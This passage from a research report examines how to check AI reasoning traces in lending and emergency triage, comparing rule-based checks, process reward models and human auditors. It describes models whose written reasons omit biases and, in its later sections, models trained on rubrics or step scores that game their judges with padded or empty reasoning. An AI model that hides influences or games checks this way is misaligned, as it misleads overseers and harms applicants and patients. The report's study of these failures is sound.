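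That result is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't contradict the loan experiment. An explanation can describe the main factors well and still omit one that changes a few decisions in a hundred. An applicant who reads that her ratio was too high has probably learned something useful about how the model decides, but she can't rule out that her religion also counted.

### When the stated reasons are enough

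Another reply is that validity matters more than faithfulness. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying a similar case from its training, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use the explanation to verify the diagnosis, even though it doesn't describe how the model reached it. They worry, however, that such explanations lead people to trust them too much and hide systematic errors.

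The reply works well for some loans. Suppose the applicant's ratio is 45%, the limit is 43%, and the policy allows no exceptions. A program can recompute the ratio from the file and confirm that the lender had to refuse the loan, so religion made no difference to the outcome even if it influenced the model.

At 40%, the policy allows either decision. The program can confirm the ratio, but it can't confirm that 40% is too risky for this borrower. If that reason were enough for a refusal, the lender would also have refused the other applicant, whose finances were the same. Whether the reason is enough therefore depends partly on how the lender treats other applicants, which a single trace doesn't include. The same problem arises with exceptions, because a lender can be biased in choosing which applicants get a waiver of the 43% limit even if every refusal is valid.

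Sometimes several reasons would each justify a refusal. Suppose the applicant with the 45% ratio also has too short a credit history, but the trace mentions only the ratio. She pays off her car loan and reapplies at 38%, but the lender refuses her again. The first trace gave a valid reason that was of little use to her. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies how a correct reason for a refusal can differ from advice that the applicant can use. Where the law asks for the reasons that the lender actually used, giving another valid reason may not be enough.

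But "the reasons actually used" can be hard to identify. If a refusal has two reasons, each sufficient on its own, changing either one leaves the refusal in place, so a test that changes one fact at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of medical AI, used removal to test the 156 symptoms that models cited and found that only 19.2% drove the answer. The same problem may partly explain this low figure. Some of the other symptoms may have been padding, and some may have been good evidence that other symptoms made redundant.

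*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that a measure of faithfulness has to reflect what an explanation is for and what the rules require it to disclose. Its main example is a procedure by Wells Fargo researchers for generating the reasons in credit refusal notices. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to measure validity and faithfulness separately, which seems sensible for lenders too, since the 45% refusal mostly needs a valid trace while the 40% refusal needs evidence about what drove it.

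### When the model needs the text

Traces may also be more trustworthy on hard tasks. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, its answer has to depend on them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, as well as work on "performative" reasoning, in which the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of the written reasoning to task difficulty.

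A lender can test whether the model needs its written reasoning by rerunning past refusals and asking for only the decision. If the model still refuses nearly all the same applicants, it probably didn't need the text. That seems likely when the task is to compare 45% with 43%. For a self-employed borrower with two years of bank statements, the model may need to write out the monthly totals. If so, a program that checks those totals is checking figures that the decision used.

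Judging whether the income is stable is a softer task, and *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports that written reasoning often adds little on such tasks. It also reports that a trace can influence the model's answer without being faithful. Even when a model needs the written reasoning as a whole, it may not need each step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that reasoning raised one model's accuracy on medical questions by 76 points, yet individual steps mattered only about 1% of the time. A reviewer who found a false step in such a trace would learn little about whether the answer was wrong.

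*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) notes that a trace can leave something out even when the model needs it to reach an answer. The model may need its monthly totals to work out a borrower's income, yet the borrower's religion may still change the final decision without appearing in the trace. The model's need for the trace therefore gives a lender more reason to trust the calculations in it than its account of a close decision.

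### Tests across many cases

Researchers found the unstated influences on loans and triage by comparing many decisions. A lender or hospital can do the same, whether or not it trusts the written reasoning. In the largest such test in this report, *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed in the patient's gender and first name. The triage level changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

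Frequent changes don't always mean that one group does worse. The model with the 43.8% rate erred almost equally in both directions, while DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the lower urgency to the female version about twice as often as to the male one. Averages can also hide differences. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that gender and ethnicity had little weight overall, yet the model scored candidates differently depending on their apparent group.

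Asking for written reasoning made the triage levels less stable in four of the five models that Young and Matthews tested. Removing the patient's name, age and gender worked much better for Gemini 3 Flash, reducing the share of changed levels from 11.7% to 0.5%. About 0.4% of levels changed even when an identical case was repeated, so almost all of the remaining changes could be random variation.

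Detecting a small effect takes a large sample. If about 14% of paired loan decisions flip, as the figures for Claude Sonnet 4 imply, a lender would need roughly 800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 3.7 points, and nearly 5,000 for a shift of 1.5 points. The lender also has to think of an attribute before testing it. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose attributes, but they acknowledge that their method can't find a bias that neither a person nor a model proposes. Rule-based checks have much the same limitation.

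A shift across thousands of applications doesn't show that religion decided a particular refusal. To test that, the lender can rerun the applicant's file, perhaps 100 times with the sentence about religion and 100 times without it. If the model refuses 90 times with the sentence and 20 times without, religion clearly mattered in this case. If the counts are 52 and 48, the test hasn't found an effect, though a small one could still exist.

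People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but Barez and colleagues defend holding models to a higher standard. They argue that investigators can question people and compare their accounts with documents, and that researchers may inspect the inside of a model in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. A model can also decide the same application 200 times without remembering it, which a loan officer can't do.

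If the tests find an influence, the simplest remedy is to delete the attribute before the model sees the file. This won't always be enough, because a postcode or a college can carry some of the same information. The deletion also has to happen early in the process. When Wang and colleagues hid race only from the last step of their triage teams, the gap remained, because the earlier agents had already seen the patient's race and set their triage levels.

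## Which errors each method finds

A lender choosing between these methods needs to know which errors each would find in its own files. Researchers have mostly tested the methods separately and on different material, so a comparison has to combine measured catch rates with reasoning about which errors each method can detect.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) describe a tool they built with a German expert witness to draft reports on damaged medical devices. Before the language model writes anything, a fixed program checks that the required inputs are there. Afterwards, the tool uses fixed patterns to compare the dates, numbers and identifiers in the draft with the source, and a similarity score to compare the free-text statements. In tests with planted errors, the program found all the missing inputs. The patterns found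 83% of the altered values and 90% of the missing ones, while the similarity score found 72% of the invented statements and 65% of the omitted ones.

The program compares values exactly but still missed 17% of the altered ones, probably because it can compare a value only after a pattern has matched it in the text.

### Nine errors

In this table, M marks cells based on measurement and A marks cells based on argument. The measured figures for rules come from Sigloch and Benzmüller, those for process reward models from Zheng and colleagues, and the one for auditors from Arcuschin and colleagues. All the catch rates are for planted errors. The last column assumes the auditor has the file, the policy and enough time.

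| Error | Rule-based check | Process reward model | Human auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum | Yes, if it can locate the figures (A) | Usually: 97.5% of altered numbers (M) | Yes, by recalculating (A) |
| Skipped rule | Yes, with a list of required steps (A) | Often: 68.8% of omitted safety checks (M) | Yes, with the procedure at hand (A) |
| Value that contradicts the record | Usually, if it can match the value to the record: 83% (M) | Doubtful: 96.7% of verdicts stayed the same with another patient's details (M) | Yes, with the record open (A) |
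| Invented fact | Only if the fact should have its own field (A) | Sometimes, with the record (A) | Yes, with the record or a phone call (A) |
| Relevant fact left out | Usually, if the fact is a value in the source: 90% (M) | About half: 53.4% of missing prerequisites (M) | Yes, if it is in the file or the auditor asks about it (A) |
| Misread free text | No, unless a model first turns the text into data (A) | Possibly, with the original text (A) | Yes, with the original text (A) |
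| Wrong policy applied | Yes, if the file shows which policy applies (A) | Only with the current policy as input (A) | Yes, with training on the policy (A) |
| Conclusion that contradicts the reasoning | Yes, if both are in named fields (A) | Probably, with the whole trace (A) | Yes, with the whole trace (A) |
| Undisclosed influence | No (A) | No (A) | Not from one file; paired tests found 85% of planted biases (M) |

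The auditor's column has the most yeses but only one measurement. A yes in that column means that a competent person could find the error, but it is little indication of how often a tired auditor would find it. Most of the yeses for rules depend on the information being in a predictable place.

Rules are well suited to catching contradictions because a program can sometimes detect them without relying on the explanation. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which a trading model wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, far beyond the 10% daily limit. The model then tried to sell at that price and called the order compliant. The simulator's program compared the order with the limit and rejected it.

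### Two traces with the same score

A clinical example shows how much the exact form of a rule matters. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a network of programs, models and people for auditing AI reasoning, describes a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat. Two traces calculate his CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which uses eight rules to estimate stroke risk. He gets one point for high blood pressure and one for diabetes, and the total of 2 means he should take a blood thinner.

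Both traces reach 2. One applies the eight rules in turn and takes each fact from the right part of the notes. The other has four faults:

- It compares the age limit of 75 with the patient's weight (85 kg), then with his creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function (1.4), and awards no points for age.
- It skips the rule for ages 65 to 74.
- It infers high blood pressure from the creatinine, although the notes state the diagnosis.
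- It deals with vascular disease and sex in a single step.

A check on the final score passes both traces. A completeness check would fail the faulty one, because it has six scoring steps for eight rules. Leng and colleagues used this kind of count in their audits.

The confusion about age is harder to catch. The figures 58, 85 and 1.4 are all in the notes, so a source check that only looks for matching numbers passes them. A program that recalculates the points also gets zero, because 58 is below 75. To find the fault, a rule has to check that the number compared with the age limit came from the age field.

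The inference about blood pressure could also pass, because the patient does have high blood pressure. A process reward model might mark the step down for relying on weak evidence, and a doctor probably would. The fourth fault hardly seems to be a fault, because the patient is male and has no vascular disease, so both rules give zero. A check that required separate steps would raise what many doctors would call a false alarm.

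The other three faults could harm a different patient. Suppose a man of 76 has the same conditions but a normal creatinine of 0.9. He should score 4, with two points for age and one each for high blood pressure and diabetes. The same faulty reasoning would give him only the point for diabetes, and he might not get a blood thinner.

This example illustrates the three methods but doesn't test them. Huang and colleagues also report that 27% to 38% of model outputs in their experiments had the right answer but wrong reasoning, so the problem isn't confined to invented cases.

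### The ChatGPT Health test

In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance. They compared the 960 answers with the urgency ratings three physicians had agreed on.

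ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies and too much urgency in 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians.

Some of the explanations described a danger that the advice didn't reflect. In one asthma case, the tool identified early warning signs of respiratory failure but advised waiting instead of seeking emergency treatment. Mount Sinai describes this pattern as frequent but doesn't give a count.

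In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced the 52% to 33 of 64 answers. The 64 answers covered only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and 28 of the 33 were about asthma. A physician who reviewed answers for the replication also doubted that immediate emergency care was the only defensible advice for the asthma patient.

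Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the four cases to six other models. In the original question format, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same messages by choosing a letter. Every free-text answer counted as a failure recommended same-day care, which the AI judges had scored as "within 24 to 48 hours".

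So the test gives a poor estimate of how often AI triage misses emergencies. It still documents an error that a rule could catch.

### Comparing danger signs with urgency

The program would fail any trace that records a danger sign as present but recommends less than emergency care, and a nurse would then review the case. This rule would have flagged the asthma answer, even though the program couldn't tell whether the patient was in danger.

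Someone has to list the danger signs, and *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* offers a starting point. The paper's categories include emergencies and abnormal vital signs, which the Emergency Severity Index already covers, as well as injuries from events such as a long fall and vague symptoms such as occasional dizziness. A hospital would probably leave the vague symptoms out of the rule because they would trigger it constantly.

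The rule is much less reliable on prose. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient with heart disease who reports occasional chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The model replies that the symptoms fit anxiety, lists severe chest pain and fainting as red flags, and recommends emergency care if either occurs. A keyword check would find the red flags and "emergency care", and might pass the answer. Clinicians judged it a mistake because the model had made urgent care conditional. By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected made more urgent care conditional on something the patient had yet to check or report.

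People and AI judges can also read the same advice differently. In an example from *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), two AI judges read a model's answer about asthma as recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician thought the model had put off the decision and should have made a definite urgent recommendation.

A hospital could avoid much of this by requiring separate fields for danger signs that are present, danger signs that are absent, and the recommended urgency. But requiring a fixed answer may change the recommendation. In a separate experiment on one asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked each model 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care every time in free text and never when it had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended it 25 times in free text and 4 times when choosing a letter, while two Claude models recommended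 it every time in both formats. A hospital should compare the model's decisions with and without the required fields before relying on the rule.

The rule also can't find a danger sign that the model's questions didn't cover. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) warns that a model may list a dangerous diagnosis without looking for the missing sign or ordering the right test. A further rule could require an answer about each relevant sign whenever such a diagnosis appears in the trace. If neither the diagnosis nor the sign appears there, a nurse has to notice the omission, ideally while the patient can still answer questions.

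Catching too much urgency requires the opposite rule, one that flags emergency recommendations that name no danger sign. The 65% figure suggests that this rule might flag many recommendations.

### Dividing the work

Hybrid designs check each part of a trace with the method that suits it. *LAVA* (2026), a system for auditing financial documents, uses a language model to apply rules about meaning. For rules about numbers, the model writes only a formula, and ordinary code does the calculation. A second model compares the formula with the rule, because code can correctly calculate a formula that is itself wrong, such as the earlier debt ratio that left out the new payment.

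TRUST divides the checking by difficulty. Programs check single calculations, models check ordinary reasoning steps, and human experts check the hardest steps and the overall strategy. Huang and colleagues put the error rates at zero for programs, about 5% for models and about 30% for people. These rates can't be used to rank the methods, because people check the hardest steps. The zero rate means only that a program runs its test correctly, and the test may still be the wrong one.

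Splitting up a trace can also hide errors. TRUST gives each auditor only fragments, to protect the developer's trade secrets, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an error spanning several fragments may go unnoticed if each looks sound alone. For example, a trace that shows a ratio over the limit on one page and an approved loan on the next could pass.

*LiveMACE* (2026) tested AI trading agents, using programs to check whether they obeyed trading rules and AI auditors to judge whether their reasoning about the rules was auditable. DeepSeek-V3.2 obeyed the rules well but did consistently worse on auditability, so neither check could have replaced the other. Most violations involved only a few rules, especially the limit on how much an agent could hold in one asset. If lending errors are similarly concentrated, a handful of rules could catch many of them.

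### What a second check adds

Suppose a rule-based check finds 20% of errors and a process reward model finds 60%. The gain from using both depends on how many errors they both find:

| Overlap | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| Independent | 12% | 32% |
| Complete: the model finds everything the rules find | 20% | 40% |

If the rules find 20% of the errors and the model finds 60%, the share they miss together depends on how much their findings overlap. If the checks are independent, they miss 32% of the errors, which is 40% of the 80% that the rules miss. If the model finds every error that the rules find, they miss 40%, the same as the model alone. In general, if the checks find shares *a* and *b* of the errors and both find share *c*, together they miss 1 − *a* − *b* + *c*.

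Different checks often don't miss errors independently, because they tend to be good at catching the same ones. Suppose 50 of 100 errors are wrong figures and 50 are misread notes. The rules find 40% of the wrong figures and none of the misread notes, or 20 errors in all. The process reward model finds 90% of the wrong figures and 30% of the misread notes, or 60 errors. Even if the two checks miss wrong figures independently of each other, together they miss 3 wrong figures and 35 misread notes. That total of 38 is only 2 fewer than the model misses alone.

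If the model instead finds 35% of the wrong figures and 85% of the misread notes, it still finds 60 errors, but the number that both it and the rules miss falls to 27. A lender that already has good arithmetic checks should therefore choose a model for its skill with free text, even if another model catches more errors overall.

Two AI judges may share more errors than a rule and an AI judge do. The safety calculations in TRUST assume independent errors, but Huang and colleagues concede that several language models may make similar mistakes and suggest using model families from different developers. Errors can also overlap when one method sees another's results. The AI auditors in *LiveMACE* received the programs' results along with the traces, so agreement between an auditor and a program is weaker evidence than if each had worked alone.

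The lender can measure how often both checks miss the same fault by running them on the same faulty traces and counting the traces that pass both. But this count includes only faults that somebody has already found, so it leaves out faults that every check misses, such as a debt missing from the file.

### False alarms and the order of checks

Using both checks also increases false alarms. Suppose 40 of 1,000 traces are faulty, the rules raise false alarms on 5% of sound traces and the model on 10%, and the checks are independent. The model alone finds 24 faulty traces and raises 96 false alarms. A loan officer who reviews every trace that either check flags would see about 27 faulty traces and 139 false alarms.

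The lender finds three more faulty traces but also gets 43 more false alarms. At 20 minutes each, clearing those false alarms would take about 14 hours. The extra work may be worthwhile for a large loan, but less so for a small one that the officer can easily correct later. In an emergency department, a false alarm may also take a nurse away from a sicker patient. Reviewing only traces that both checks flag would reduce the false alarms to about 5, but it would find only about 5 of the 40 faulty traces.

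Checking can shift work to people. Sigloch and Benzmüller found that the expert using the device-report tool spent half as long writing but twice as long on the final review. The total time still fell by 30%, although they timed only six reports by one person. Their main results don't include false alarm rates, so it's unclear how much of the extra review time the expert spent on needless warnings.

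Running the cheapest check first usually saves money. In that tool, checking for required inputs took less than 20 milliseconds, while comparing the free-text statements took 16.6 seconds per chapter. In TRUST, a check by a program costs up to 1 cent, a check by a model up to 10 cents, and a check by a person $1 to $10. If programs check 65 of 100 steps, models 28 and people 7, the checks by people account for about 95% of the cost, so catching an error before it reaches an expert saves a good deal of money.

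The order of the checks affects only the cost of the review, unless a trace that passes one check skips the rest, in which case the order also affects the catch rate. For example, if the rules find 20% of 40 faulty traces, an auditor who sees only the traces that failed can confirm at most 8, because the other 32 never reach the auditor. This is another reason to audit a random sample as well.

In triage, the danger-sign rule should run before the urgency level takes effect, while a nurse can still go back to the patient. Slower checks can run afterward, but a patient with a recorded danger sign shouldn't have to wait for them.

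## Whether reasoning comes to be written to pass the check

Most of the catch rates so far come from traces that nobody had adapted to the check. Once a lender or hospital starts using a check, the traces can change in three ways. A developer can train the model on the check's results, the system can discard a trace that fails and generate another, or the prompt can describe what the check looks for. Each of these raises the pass rate but may not improve the decisions.

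A model can come to write reasoning that passes a check without intending to. Suppose a check requires a line about kidney function before a scan with contrast dye. A model can pass by looking up the patient's blood test and reporting the result, or by writing "kidney function considered" for every patient. Training makes whichever response passed more likely, retrying keeps it, and an instruction to include the line produces the line whether or not the model looked up the test. Like simple programs, AI judges can accept empty statements. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high marks that judges give to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

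### Retrying until a trace passes

Suppose a check passes 80% of faulty traces, which is realistic given that Leng and colleagues' audit for skipped rules flagged only about a fifth of wrong answers. If the model gets a case wrong every time and the system allows three independent attempts, all three fail the check only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so at least one faulty trace passes 99.2% of the time.

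The table applies this to 1,000 loan applications. The model always gets 100 of them wrong, and the check passes 95% of sound traces.

| | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces that pass | 80 | 99.2 |
| Faulty traces that the check flags | 20 | 0.8 |
| Sound traces that the check flags | 45 | 0.1 |
| Cases for a loan officer to review | 65 | About 1 |

Retrying removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also removes the real warnings. The pass rate rises from 93.5% to 99.9%, although the model is wrong as often as before. If the system stores only the final trace, nobody can tell that 20 of the faulty cases first failed the check.

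Real attempts aren't fully independent. If the model makes the same detectable mistake each time, the trace keeps failing and the warning remains. But some systems give the model the reason for the failure, so it can fix only the line that failed. The Royal Bank of Canada system described earlier can repair a failed draft as well as replace it.

A better check reduces the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated checkers, cites an AI judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test. At that rate, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer accepted in three independent attempts would be 71%. Another scorer accepted 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers, so the same chance would be about 6%, but it also rejected 39.2% of correct answers.

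Usually the model gets a case right some of the time. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that retrying until an attempt passes produces a wrong result. The chance is *b* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the probability that an attempt is right and passes, and *b* is the probability that it is wrong and passes. If the model gets a difficult application right one time in ten, and the check is the same as before, then *a* is 0.095, *b* is 0.72, and the accepted trace is wrong 88% of the time. Allowing more attempts doesn't lower this figure.

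*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect on computer programs by taking those that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and running them on a larger, hidden set of tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set but failed the second, and some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers included a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It could be zero when the penalty exceeded the benefit of a correct program. Lending can easily have the same imbalance, with a bad loan costing the lender more than a good one earns.

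### Loan officers who retry

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found that loan officers at a large European bank changed applicants' figures to get loans approved. The officers typed the figures into a program, which rejected anyone whose rating fell below a cut-off. They couldn't overrule the program, but they could enter different figures and ask for a new rating. Their bonuses depended on the loans they made, not on whether borrowers repaid.

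Officers requested 442,255 ratings for 242,011 applications, an average of 1.83 per application. In one case, a customer with a monthly income of €1,900 and liabilities of €23,000 applied to borrow €4,000 and narrowly missed the cut-off. The officer changed the income to €1,950 and the liabilities to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then tried liabilities of €19,000, and the application failed. The officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

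Some retries are honest corrections, but those shouldn't make loans riskier, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts was associated with 10% to 15% more defaults. When the bank tightened its cut-off in January 2009, the extra attempts moved to the new cut-off. In a later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimated the cost to the bank at 1.5 percentage points of its return on equity.

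Unlike an automatic retry loop, these officers had a motive, but the bank's official systems likewise kept only the last attempt for each application. The researchers could study the earlier attempts because one risk-management system had stored them all.

### Training on rubrics and step scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For open-ended medical questions, the scorer is often an AI judge with a rubric, which is a list of criteria worth points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) both report on small models trained with medical rubrics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics, with scores from process reward models as the only reward. All three studies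 also included a measure of quality that was not used in training.

| Study and reward | The kind of score that training rewarded | Separate measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical rubric | Rose from 26.6 to 32.1 | Score on doctors' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, medical rubric | Rose to 72% | Stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%, then averaged 28.2% late in training |
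| Tiwari and colleagues, Skywork step scores | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Right answers never exceeded 3–4% |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen step scores | Rose to 1.0 | Right answers fell to 0% |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to how the points are added up. A correct triage decision may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to write. The researchers saw the effect before any training, when they edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rephrasing changed it.

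After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which penalises burying the referral in a long text. An AI judge applied the doctors' criteria, so the exact size of the fall in the model's score is uncertain. However, two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in more than nine tenths.

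The problem is worse when the judge is weak. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined the criteria that a model newly met at each stage of training, according to the judge that supplied its reward. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all rejected cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them.

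Even the better judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The panel preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Without the rubric, it rated the trained model as more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

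The most extreme result came from the model trained on step scores from the Qwen scorer, the smaller of the two that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues released. That scorer had done fairly well at locating errors, but the model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which got a perfect score because it contains no mistake. When trained with the Skywork scorer, the model wrote elaborate wrong solutions instead. Rephrasing them without changing the mathematics lowered their average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The average before training was 0.246, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain.

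This experiment was close to a worst case. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were far too hard for it, so it had little chance of raising its score by being right. It also got no reward for right answers. Zhu and colleagues warn that using step scores alone can lead to this sort of gaming, which is why Fin-PRM also checks whether the final answer is correct. Training with step scores did improve accuracy in the Fin-PRM and FaithMed experiments described earlier, but the harm can come late. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes AI agents whose success rate rose at first and then fell, while their step scores kept climbing.

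All of these rewards came from AI judges or learned scorers. With fixed programs, the effect on written reasoning depends largely on the easiest way to pass. The easiest way to pass a check that recalculates the debt ratio from the loan file is to write the correct ratio, whereas a completeness check can be passed most easily by putting something in every field. A developer who wants to use rules in training would do better to start with checks that are easiest to pass by writing the correct answer.

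### A compliance model trained on its judge

In *Judging by the Rules*, a paper from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) trained a model called CALLM to decide whether a sentence in an Australian company's modern slavery statement meets one of nine reporting criteria, and to justify its decision by the rules. CALLM reads the sentence and the rules for that criterion, writes a justification, and answers yes or no. In training, it earned up to one point each for the right format, the required tags, the right answer, and an AI judge's score for how well the justification followed the rules. So CALLM was trained on the results of the check and was also given instructions about what the check looked for.

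CALLM's yes-or-no answers improved, with an average F1 score of 0.639 over the nine criteria, compared with 0.559 for a version trained without the judge. Annotators had labelled the right answers in advance, so passing the judge's check couldn't raise this score by itself. But CALLM also had 5,000 more training steps than the other version, according to an extended edition of the paper, *Judging by the Rules* (2025), and these may account for some of the gain.

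The evidence on the justifications is weaker, because the judge that scored them had also supplied the training reward. It gave CALLM an average of 0.74 and GPT-4o 0.53. A model that had learned only what this judge favours could get the same result. The judge preferred CALLM on all nine criteria, including five where GPT-4o's answers were more accurate:

| Criterion | F1, CALLM | F1, GPT-4o | Judge's score, CALLM | Judge's score, GPT-4o |
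|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Structure | 0.572 | 0.658 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Operations | 0.632 | 0.651 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Remediation | 0.570 | 0.601 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Effectiveness | 0.439 | 0.492 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

This doesn't prove that CALLM was gaming the judge, because GPT-4o may have reached right answers but given vague reasons for them. Xu and colleagues describe many of its justifications this way.

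The researchers also asked five volunteers to compare 54 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them. CALLM won 200 of the 270 votes. This is better evidence because the volunteers had no part in the training, but none was an expert in the field and they used the same criteria as the judge. The volunteers preferred GPT-4o on two criteria. One was remediation, where the judge had favoured CALLM by the widest margin even though GPT-4o's answers were more accurate. The researchers suggest that people sometimes prefer fluent writing to fidelity to the rules. With 30 votes per criterion, the difference could also be due to chance, but the same pattern would appear if CALLM had learned to game the judge.

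The evaluation could therefore detect gaming that made the answers worse, but it could easily miss gaming confined to the justifications. A stronger test would have compliance lawyers mark each step as true or false without seeing the judge's dimensions, and would report how highly the judge scores justifications for wrong answers. Xu and colleagues did find some verbose or generic reasoning that matched the rules only nominally. In early runs, the model earned rewards with extremely long, poor text. The researchers nearly eliminated this by increasing the penalty for drifting away from the original model, but short justifications can be empty too. They sensibly intend to have an expert review every justification.

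### Clinical notes written for billing

Few experiments isolate the effect of telling a model what a check looks for, but hospitals have long told their doctors what checks on their notes look for. A doctor in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, an observational study, described designing note templates to meet every financial and legal requirement, with the skin examination listed separately because it would not count otherwise. One interviewee described a good note as "one that meets billing requirements".

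Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, compared the notes of nine emergency physicians in training with what observers recorded them doing in 180 patient encounters. The observers could confirm 38.5% of the groups of symptoms that the notes listed as reviewed and 53.2% of the body systems listed as examined. They may have missed some of the rest, and the study doesn't establish that billing rules caused the gap. A completeness check would have passed the unconfirmed entries too.

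Notes have also become longer and more repetitive. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that notes at one academic medical centre grew by 60% between 2009 and 2018. By 2018, more than half of the typical note in 38 of 46 specialties repeated the patient's previous note. Even when repeated text is accurate, it can make the important information hard to find.

In a randomised study, *Exploring the Impact of Standardized, Condition-Specific Note Templates*, templates led trainee doctors to document more of what quality measures require without taking longer over their notes. The study measured only what the doctors wrote, and it would take an observer in the room to find out whether they also did more for their patients.

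### Keeping a pass informative

One remedy is a second check that the model has never trained on and that its prompt doesn't describe. Hidden tests like this exposed most of the gaps above, and Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have seen no gap if they had used the same tests to accept programs and to evaluate them. A lender can't hide its credit policy from a model that has to apply it, but it can keep some tests hidden, such as changing the income in a copy of the file and seeing whether the trace changes accordingly. These tests lose their value if the lender uses the results to retrain the model, retry cases or choose between models.

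Rotating the criteria helps less. Yang and colleagues randomly left out about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut worked every time. Late in training, this raised the scores given by the stronger judge by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, their largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria missing.

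Developers can also repair the rubric. The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts related criteria into groups and gives points only if the answer satisfies a whole group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The score on doctors' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, though the untrained model covered fewer of the rubric's other requirements. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and fixing such defects before training.

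Comparing the reasoning with outside records works differently, because the model can't rewrite those records. Observers in the examination room revealed the doubtful notes, and defaults revealed the edited loan applications. Defaults take months or years to appear, so a lender also needs faster comparisons, such as checking the income in the trace against a payslip or tax record.

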